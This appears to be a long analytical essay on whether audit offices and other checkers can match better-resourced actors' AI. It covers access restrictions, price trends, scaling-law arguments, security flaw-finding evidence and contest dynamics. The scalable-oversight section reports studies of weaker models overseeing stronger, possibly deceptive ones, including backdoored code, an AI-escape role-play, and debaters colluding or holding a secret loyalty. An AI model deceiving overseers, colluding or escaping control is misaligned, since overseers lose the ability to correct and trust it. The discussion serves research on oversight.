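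In June 2026, a suspension of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 put users outside the United States in a similar position, and a review in the United Kingdom followed. An audit office abroad that relied on Fable 5 would have had to switch models mid-investigation, however much it was willing to pay.

Leicht expects restrictions like these to become normal, and not only for security reasons. Developers are short of chips, so each new customer takes capacity from an existing one, and a small foreign customer has little bargaining power. The US government may also start using access as leverage in trade talks and other disputes. He suggests that allied countries offer American data centres cheap energy in return for contracts that guarantee frontier access. A medium-sized country might manage that, but its newspapers and courts would then depend for access on their own government, which they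 may need to check.

### Who should get a head start?

Selective early access gives defenders time to fix software. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, defenders who get the best closed model immediately have about that long before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. UK AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders.

Attackers can move quickly once the window closes. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Without a head start, the people who maintain such software would be racing everyone else from the first day. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to every audit office and newspaper that asked, some logins would probably have ended up with criminals.

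Developers choose partners for their ability to fix important software, which has little to do with checking power. Such a list would include a large software company but not a court, an opposition party or a reporter, even though the ministry they are watching might get access as a government body. The developer could also leave out its own critics without any bad motive, since a short list is easier to secure.

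People without access to frontier models can use open ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This difference is a good reason to give hospitals early access, but it doesn't show that a developer should decide alone who else gets it.

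The case for a head start is strongest when the head start is short and serves a specific repair job. It doesn't justify denying auditors and legislators abilities that the head of government already has, which is why Forethought wants trusted checkers to have the same access as the people they check. A legislature could write the criteria for early access and let an independent body apply them. The developer would still control the model, but it would have to give a reason for refusing the audit office access.

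## Do falling prices close the gap or lift both sides?

Falling prices lift both sides, and they close the gap only where there is a limit to how well anyone can do a task. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the audit office and the ministry can both afford ten times as much of it. The office eventually catches up on tasks with a top score, such as reading invoices correctly, because the ministry can't improve beyond that score. But the ministry's lead can keep growing on measures without a limit, such as how long a job a model can finish by itself. Progress at the frontier may also have doubled in speed since late 2025, which would mean that each month of waiting puts the office further behind than it did before.

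### When everything gets ten times cheaper

Training a program to correctly label 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of savings like this. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone also gets better performance for the same money.

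In their example, a large investor is the first to reach a new ability, followed later by a company with a moderate budget and eventually by an individual. But the large investor has benefited from the same savings, so by then it has something better.

The two effects that Pilz et al. describe for training costs also apply to inference. On AISI's hacking task, a tenfold increase in budget raises the success rate by 18 percentage points. In this example, the office starts with enough money for a 5% success rate, the ministry spends a hundred times as much, and both budgets stay fixed.

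| Fall in price | Office's success rate | Ministry's success rate | Ministry's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 41% | 36 |
| 10-fold | 23% | 59% | 36 |
| 100-fold | 41% | 77% | 36 |
| 1,000-fold | 59% | 95% | 36 |
| 10,000-fold | 77% | 100% | 23 |
| 100,000-fold | 95% | 100% | 5 |

A price cut multiplies what both budgets can buy by the same number, so the ministry can still buy a hundred times as much as the office and its lead stays at 36 points. After a hundredfold fall in price, the office gets the 41% that the ministry had at the start, which is the access effect. The ministry now gets 77% for the same money as before, which is the performance effect.

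The office only starts to catch up when the ministry approaches 100%. If prices fell tenfold a year, that would take more than three years. (A real curve would probably bend before it reached 100%, so the lead would start shrinking somewhat earlier.)

Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one. A ceiling can also be practical, as with an app that only has to understand a fixed list of spoken commands and doesn't become more useful by learning rare words. Once a model copies every supplier's name and every amount correctly for the auditors, a more expensive model can't do that part of the job any better.

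The table may understate the ministry's lead, because the ministry might increase its budget. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones. If the ministry spent ten times as much and the office didn't, the ministry's lead would grow from 36 to 54 points.

Cheaper AI can even encourage the richer side to spend more. An Epoch AI essay argued in early 2025 that more efficient training would increase demand for chips. Many commentators had expected demand to fall after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual compute. But algorithms had been getting more efficient for a decade, and spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold over the same period. A more efficient algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile because the run produces a better model.

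The same essay points out that some improvements help small budgets more than others. Distillation mostly has an access effect, since it copies what a stronger model can already do. But DeepSeek's changes to its model's design should also improve the largest models, so the leaders can adopt them and move further ahead.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (July 2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap will eventually close even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. Meek models are ones that people train or run on a small budget.

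Their argument is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If it gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 90%, the loss is 0.11. Developers average this over a large amount of text. The average falls with training compute C according to

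L = A · C^(−α) + L₀

No amount of compute can push the loss below L₀, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches L₀ as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above L₀.

They assume that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and that everyone benefits from both. A meek developer who spends $1,000 every year therefore gets 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The richest developer also starts at $1,000 but increases its investment 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. (The 3.57 comes from dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by the 1.4 for hardware.)

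If both start with compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

A · C₀^(−α) · (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

The table gives the results, starting from 10^20 operations. I subtract the floor from both losses, and the gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Year | Rich developer's budget | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Rich developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
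| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

At first both developers can reduce their loss a lot, and the rich one does so faster. After a few years the rich developer is so close to the lowest achievable loss that it has little left to gain, while the meek one is still improving.

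To find when the gap is widest, set the derivative of the difference to zero:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57)

The numerator is 0.658 and ln 3.57 is 1.27, so with α = 0.155 the gap peaks after 3.3 years. An older study of language models found α = 0.057, which puts the peak at 9.1 years, though the paper rounds this to about ten.

The years are counted from when the small budget could still train a leading model, which was 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that OpenAI spent on GPT-2. A developer who kept to that budget would have been furthest behind in about 2022 with the larger exponent, but won't be until 2028 with the smaller one.

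The budgets in the table also become implausibly large. Nobody has spent $195 billion on a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It also warned that companies may cut back sharply if they don't earn the money back. But the argument doesn't depend much on these budgets. When Gundlach and his co-authors stopped the growth in investment after five years, the gap hardly changed, because the rich developer was already getting so little for its money.

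On the same assumptions, the difference in loss shrinks, but the meek developer's lag in time grows by almost half a year every year. After five years, it is 2.4 years behind the rich developer. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the rich one had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The argument for convergence therefore depends on later years of progress being worth less and less.

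What the rich developer does while its lead is large also matters. Gundlach and his co-authors call this period a governance window, when regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and trusted organisations can learn how to handle powerful models. They add that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power. If that group took over a country in year three, the AI that everyone else could afford in year fifteen would come too late to prevent it.

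### Running a model instead of training one

The paper also has a separate calculation for inference, which is more relevant to an audit office. It shows how good a model a user can get by spending one cent per million tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues took the slowest price decline in Epoch AI's 2025 study, ninefold a year, and assumed that the user can run a model nine times larger each year. A model nine times larger normally needs nine times as much training text, and therefore 81 times as much training compute, so running one is like having that much more training compute. Multiplying by 2.8 for better algorithms gives a 227-fold improvement each year, compared with 14-fold for the frontier. The user catches up quickly and can then run the best model available.

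This depends on how fast prices fall. If they fall by a factor of k each year, the user gains on the frontier in compute terms only when

k² × 2.8 > 14

so k has to be more than about 2.2. The estimates of five- to thirteenfold a year are well above this, but Zhu's 1.7-fold is below it. At Zhu's rate the user's effective compute would grow about eightfold a year, more slowly than the frontier's, and only the floor in the loss would eventually bring them together.

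The calculation also covers only models that answer directly, without reasoning at length first. For reasoning models, the paper relies on a hypothesis that inference compute can replace training compute at a steady rate. If that holds, extra inference should have the same diminishing returns. The paper also assumes that the best model is for sale.

Gundlach and his co-authors compared this with real models using scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They measured the gap between the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed quickly, as the inference calculation would suggest.

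The training calculation matched the test scores less well. It predicted that the disadvantage of 7-billion-parameter models would peak around 2027, several years after the largest gap in the scores. When the researchers grouped models by parameter count, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They describe the data as inconclusive. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so the gap has to close once the best models get near it.

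### What an average can hide

Two models can have nearly the same loss and very different abilities, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in a thousand reveals that a supplier of traffic equipment really makes drones. A better model gives that token a 90% chance and a worse one gives it 10%, but they do equally well on all the others. Their losses differ by 2.2 on that token but by only 0.0022 on average. In year fifteen of the table, the gap in average loss is still about 15 times as large.

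Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using arithmetic as an example. Arithmetic makes up very little of human writing, but a model has to learn its rules to predict that small part well. Abilities can also appear suddenly as compute increases. Pilz and his co-authors mention three-digit addition, where a small increase in investment took models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding.

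In defence of loss, the MIT paper calculates how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error:

N = 2.65 / difference in loss

The number of tokens an ideal observer needs to tell the models apart rises as they become more alike, which supports convergence. But the observer needs only 13 tokens at the peak gap of 0.20 and 30, or about two dozen words, after ten years. A human reader would need far more, since the ideal observer sees the exact probability that each model gave to every token. Still, a single contract has 10,000 tokens, so it seems odd to call the models nearly indistinguishable when an ideal observer can tell them apart after 30.

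### Long jobs keep the lead alive

A small difference in reliability becomes a large one when a job has many steps and any mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The table compares a model that gets 99% of steps right with one that gets 99.9% right.

| Steps in the job | 99% model | 99.9% model | Difference in points |
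|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 36.8% | 36.8 |

The choice of model would hardly matter to an auditor checking whether one invoice matches one delivery, but it could determine whether she can trace a payment through a hundred shell companies to the minister who received it.

In the MIT paper, the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. The largest gap between developers also shrinks, mostly because no model in the paper's data scored above 80%, so even the best could get five answers in a row right only about a third of the time.

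A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on, put the original conclusion on a narrower footing. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers goes to zero however much faster one of them increases its compute. For a measure P and yearly growth factors b > a > 1, this means that

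P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t increases

A performance measure is "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is provably meek, provided that more compute never makes performance worse, because both developers approach the same limit. If there is no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

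The same ability can be meek or mighty depending on how we measure it. Fogelson and her co-authors' example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They compared the frontier with a model that stays on GPT-4's training budget and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. These figures follow from their assumptions:

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
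|---|---|---|
| Frontier, longest task | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Fixed budget, longest task | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Frontier, success on a four-hour task | 87% | over 99% |
| Fixed budget, success on a four-hour task | 41% | 92% |

On four-hour tasks, the gap falls from 47 points to 8. Measured by the longest task, the frontier's lead grows from 14 times to more than 200 times. For scale, 14,000 hours is about seven years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. They assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is slower than the trend since 2024.

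With α = 0.155, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve the error rate. A thousandfold advantage in compute would cut errors to about a third, so the model could do jobs roughly three times as long, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the difference in spending suggests.

Most measures in the inference literature have a ceiling, and Fogelson and her co-authors think even the time horizon has shown sharply diminishing returns to longer runs. AISI's tests of larger token budgets were more favourable to big spenders.

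### When models learn from more than human text

The loss formula has a floor because the model is trained to predict human text, and there is only so much to learn from it. In reinforcement learning, a developer instead lets the model attempt tasks and rewards it when it succeeds. A model that practises programming this way can find methods no human has written down, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. This kind of training may also have a limit, but nobody knows where it is.

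Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds here. The question becomes what a model learns, as well as how well it learns. They are also uncertain about contests, where a tiny advantage may be enough to win. Both reservations matter a lot now that developers train their leading models heavily with reinforcement learning.

The argument also assumes that both developers get the same 2.8-fold yearly benefit from better algorithms. This may not hold even for ordinary training, because much of that progress may help only large models. One of the training studies behind *Efficiency vs Capability* found that improvements that work at every model size contribute just 1.1-fold a year. If the meek developer gets 1.1 and the frontier developer still gets 2.8, the gap peaks at 0.50 after 5.3 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it is still 0.42, almost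 five times what the original assumptions give.

Fogelson and her co-authors reply that a gap in a bounded measure closes in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. That is mathematically correct but not very useful to an auditor whose minister will be in office for four years, because the gap may take longer than that to close.

### The evidence since July 2025

The newer data don't settle the matter. Open models have stayed roughly four to eight months behind closed ones, with no clear trend, but this doesn't really test the argument. Companies such as Moonshot AI increase their budgets every year and may distil the leaders' models, so they aren't meek in the paper's sense. Fogelson and her co-authors describe the research on the gap as "sparse, ambivalent", and say the answer depends on which abilities one values.

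A closer test is what a fixed amount of money buys at inference. *The Price of Progress* found that cheap models nearly kept up with expensive ones on competition mathematics but fell behind on science questions. A handful of benchmarks is too few to show which result is typical.

Leicht objects to relying on falling prices. He writes that they might make the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview very cheap next year, but they don't mean that "Mythos 2 will be cheaper than Mythos". Frontier abilities have been getting more expensive for years, and he expects this to continue. This is the performance effect as customers experience it. The ministry will already be paying for Mythos's successor by the time the auditors can afford Mythos.

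The price trend mostly supports Leicht, with exceptions such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But his objection matters only to someone who needs the best AI available. He believes businesses and people defending computer systems do, because they compete with others who have it. An auditor matching invoices to deliveries isn't obviously in that position.

### A six-month lag at double speed

A six-month lag is worse when the frontier moves faster, and there is evidence that it now does. The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

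According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers its estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

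*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Audits involve both kinds of work.

Multiplying a checker's lag by the speed-up gives its distance from the frontier in months of progress at the old pace, as shown in the table.

| Lag | Frontier 1.4 times as fast | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
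|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 8.4 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 months | 11.2 | 16 | 24 |

By METR's central estimate, AI now progresses as much in six months as it used to in a year. The office would have to cut its lag from six months to three to be no further behind than before.

This assumes that the companies developing the auditors' models speed up too. If they don't, the lag itself grows. Suppose an open model is six months behind when frontier progress doubles in speed, and the open model's developer continues at the old pace. A year later the model is nine months behind, and in those nine months the frontier has made as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace.

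Auditors who follow only public releases would see less of the acceleration in AI R&D than a company's own executives do, and may not notice it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's (2026) case for a steady acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. With only the public ones, he writes, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace.

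Faster research could also help the office by making AI cheaper sooner. On the science questions in *The Price of Progress*, better algorithms and hardware together cut prices about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved twice as fast and hardware kept its current pace, prices would fall about 14-fold a year. A hundredfold cut would then take less than two years instead of three.

But the office gets those savings only if the methods reach the companies it buys from, and Anthropic is trying to keep them secret. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Pilz and his co-authors noted in 2023 that leading companies were publishing less about their methods. If improvements from AI-assisted research stay inside one company, that company gets the performance effect before others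 get the access effect.

METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so better models could make the research faster still. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but gives her own opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. On that path, even a three-month lag could leave the office without abilities that nobody had when it placed its order.

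The office's own procedures could become a serious problem even if nothing so dramatic happens. If it buys a model that is already six months behind the frontier and takes 18 months to approve it, the auditors start work two years behind. If AI progress doubles in speed, those two years contain four years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

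## For which checks is last year's frontier enough, and when does relative strength decide?

Last year's frontier is enough when the difficulty of a check doesn't depend on how good the aggressor's AI is, as when auditors copy every supplier's name out of an archive. Relative strength decides the outcome when the aggressor can adapt to the check, for example by rewriting a contract until nothing in it looks suspicious. In one well-studied board game, a player with a hundredth of its opponent's compute would win about one game in a hundred at best. A check that an old model can do well will still fail if the auditors finish it after the minister has taken power.

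### A fixed standard or an opponent who adapts

Some checks need a certain level of ability and no more. If c is the checker's ability and d is the difficulty of the task, the chance of success depends on

c − d

and d stays the same from year to year. Listing every payment to one company is a check of this kind, and so is searching a program for a known type of mistake. In a contest, the opponent's ability a takes the place of the difficulty, and success depends on

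c − a

Suppose the ministry's AI has an ability of 80 on some scale, the office's has 60, and a task needs 70. If both improve by 10 points a year, the office can do the task after one year. But it will still be 20 points behind the ministry in any contest.

The same job can change from one kind of check to the other. Searching contracts for the word "drone" is a fixed-level check until the minister hears about it and writes "airborne traffic camera" instead. The change can also go the other way. Once a contract is in an archive that the minister can't alter, its disguise stays the same while the auditors' models improve. An office one year behind the frontier can examine a two-year-old contract with a better model than the minister had when he wrote it, although he may have spent more on running his.

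The best measurements of fixed-level checks come from software security. A flaw that a programmer accidentally left in a program years ago doesn't become harder to find when AI improves.

### Eight cheap models and a 17-year-old flaw

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several flaws the model had found in widely used software. The most prominent was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an outsider complete control of a machine. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, wanted to know whether much cheaper models could recognise it too.

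In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the faulty code, explaining what it was for, and asking them to assess its security. The models had to answer directly, without tools. All eight recognised the flaw and rated it as serious. Most had open weights. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens, and at that price the audit office could have the ministry's whole archive read for $44.

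The models did much worse on a subtler flaw that had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. Only gpt-oss-120b explained the whole problem, though Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, described the OpenBSD code as sound.

Fort also tried more than 25 models on a short program that looked dangerous but was harmless. Many expensive models wrongly flagged it, while gpt-oss-20b correctly cleared it. Most of these results are old, and Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 passes. Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task. An audit office should therefore try several models on contracts it already understands, because a high overall ranking may be a poor guide to how well a model does this particular job.

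### Why a real search is harder

Fort had already located the faulty code, so the models didn't have to search thousands of files for it. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also told them what kind of arithmetic to think about. He acknowledged both points and described the results as an upper bound on what the models could do in an independent search.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave its models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that three flagship models and two open ones found neither flaw without extremely revealing hints. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right part of the file. That is hard to reconcile with AISLE's eight successes out of eight. Results were mixed at a third company, Vidoc Security, where Claude Opus 4.6 found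 the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The instructions and tools that testers give a model clearly affect the outcome a great deal.

False alarms are a more serious problem for auditors. After a reader's suggestion, Fort gave the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Six models examined each version three times. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* were right to focus on this, because a program that flagged all code would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the faulty version.

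If a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the ministry's honest contracts, the auditors would have to sort through almost 27,000 false alarms to find at most 20 disguised contracts. The model gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes on the repaired code, but it had only three runs. A model with a false-alarm rate of 63% would get all three right about 5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of how gpt-oss-120b would do on 40,000 contracts.

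Fort replies that a scanning system should do the work his test left out, by narrowing the search before the model looks at anything and removing false alarms in later stages. A cheap model can then examine everything, whereas the owner of an expensive one has to guess where to use it. AISLE's *System Over Model* tested such a system with six models on both faulty and repaired code.

AISLE rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with a small OpenAI model for under $100, according to *System Over Model, Tested*, an essay by the security tester clearbluejar. When clearbluejar ran the same system on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both seemed to miss the flaw, though a second run gave a different result. Clearbluejar notes that AISLE made no such claim about the harder OpenBSD flaw.

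Fort has better evidence from AISLE's full product. In May 2026, Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a very heavily checked data-transfer program. After the maintainers fixed it, AISLE found six more. The essay's author objected that AISLE had been scanning curl for months. Fort answered that AISLE had examined the corrected version in a single scan, as Mythos had with the earlier one. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort also counts three officially recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle.

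These results support Fort's claim that a good system can compete with a restricted model. They don't show that a cheap model can do so without such a system, and an audit office would need somebody to build one for contracts. AISLE sells these systems for software, so Fort has a commercial interest in his conclusion, just as Semgrep and Anthropic do in theirs.

### What the frontier model added

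Finding a flaw and building a working attack are different skills, and Mythos seems to have advanced the second much more clearly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build attacks. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from three to thirteen months.

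The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Epoch AI thinks models became more useful for finding flaws mainly because they raised fewer false alarms and were better at judging which flaws matter. A model that can build an attack can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

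Auditors mostly need to find problems, so an older model may be good enough, but a newer one with fewer false alarms can save them money. Suppose an audit office checks about 40,000 honest contracts, and an auditor needs four hours to dismiss each false alarm. An old model that wrongly flags 2% of them creates about 800 false alarms and 3,200 hours of work, while a new one that flags 0.5% creates 200 false alarms and 800 hours of work. If an auditor's time costs $50 an hour, the new model saves $120,000, so it is worth paying up to $3 more per contract to use it.

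### More findings than people can handle

Even when AI finds a problem, people may take a long time to act on it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, analysed the 2 November 2026 version. Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% of the reported flaws had a fix.

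Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure of 629, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, explains that this total includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

One reason is that many of the reports were new, but slow repair also seems to be a problem. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity compared the November ledger with the one from 8 September. In those eight weeks, Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 more findings, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

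People were also the bottleneck before the repair stage. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws the models found, about 17%, and confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. It also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, so the maintainers had to work out which flaws were real. The maintainers of curl examined 25 of 34 published reports and decided that 19 weren't security flaws.

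Letting AI write the repairs doesn't solve this yet. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from the first half of 2026 to repair six complex flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the software behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Later models may do better, but their repairs will still need to be checked.

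Well-staffed organisations can fix flaws faster. Anthropic writes that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. KIberblick runs a small scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

The audit office could easily end up in the same position as the software maintainers. The older model's alarms would take 3,200 hours to check, or about two months for ten auditors. If parliament doubled the office's AI budget but the office hired nobody, the auditors might just get a longer list. A prosecutor then has to bring a case and a court has to hear it, and more AI spending at the audit office wouldn't speed up either step.

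### What a hundredfold advantage does in Hex

In a contest, the result depends on the opponent's level as well as the checker's. The board game Hex gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the difference in compute matters. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 copies of them at different stages of training and had the copies play each other.

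A player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of D points gives a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

He found that ten times as much compute added about 500 points. With r times as much compute, the lead is therefore 500 · log10(r) and the stronger side's chance of winning is

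r^1.25 / (1 + r^1.25)

Jones also noticed that the results resembled a much simpler game, in which each player gets a number of random draws proportional to its compute and the highest draw wins. The stronger side's chance of winning is then r / (1 + r). The table shows the results of both formulas for larger advantages.

| Compute advantage | Stronger side wins, from the Elo slope | Stronger side wins, from the random-number game |
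|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 70% | 67% |
| 10 times | 95% | 91% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 99.98% | 99.9% |

These formulas depend only on the ratio r, so cheaper compute doesn't change the odds until play is close to perfect. On the 9 by 9 board, going from random to perfect play takes about 10,000 times as much compute, and beyond that more compute doesn't help. But perfect play takes seven times as much compute each time the board grows by one row and column, so in a complicated game the stronger side can keep its advantage for a long time.

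*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago, so Hex isn't a special case among board games. Jones varied training compute, which an audit office doesn't buy, but he found that compute during play also helped. A player trained with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference by searching about 15 times as much before each move.

The odds look better for a checker that needs to win only once, unless it is vastly outspent. Suppose each of the minister's 20 disguised contracts is a separate contest, with the odds given by the random-number game. If the ministry has spent ten times as much on each disguise as the office spends on uncovering it, the office has an 85% chance of uncovering at least one. The chance falls to 18% at a hundred times and 2% at a thousand times.

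### When a weaker AI judges a stronger one

AI safety researchers study a more relevant contest, called scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system has to supervise a stronger one that may be trying to deceive it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four such games. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, then a third model read the transcript and chose between the answers.

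To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. These are their estimates of how often the weaker overseer succeeds at that gap:

| Game | The overseer's job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer | 51.7% |
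| Mafia | Identify a hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate game has by far the highest success rate, but a judge could get 50% by tossing a coin, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The success rates fall further as the gap grows, and the rate for debate approaches 50%.

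The estimates also assume that the overseer gets help from a series of models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which can then check a stronger one, and so on up to the system the overseer is worried about. Every step has to succeed, so each extra step adds another chance of failure.

The effect of making each side more capable may matter more than these percentages. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. The judge's own level therefore mattered most, which makes debate more like a fixed-level check. A court could benefit from this if the auditors and the ministry each used a strong model to argue their side, provided the auditors could afford theirs. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and two copies of a model with a secret loyalty to the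 minister might do so.

The game about malicious code is the closest to a disguised contract. More capable models won more often as attackers because more of their malicious programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those by more capable models were no harder to detect, so in this test the ability to conceal didn't grow with general ability. But the programs were short, and many of the changes would have been obvious to a human. The models were also from 2025 or earlier and were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be.

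### How far politics resembles a game

Unlike Hex players, who can see the whole board, auditors see only the files that the ministry gives them. The minister can also win without outthinking anyone, by dismissing the head of the audit office or ignoring a court order. Compute parity wouldn't help with either problem. Elo ratings describe averages over many games, while a country may face only one serious takeover attempt.

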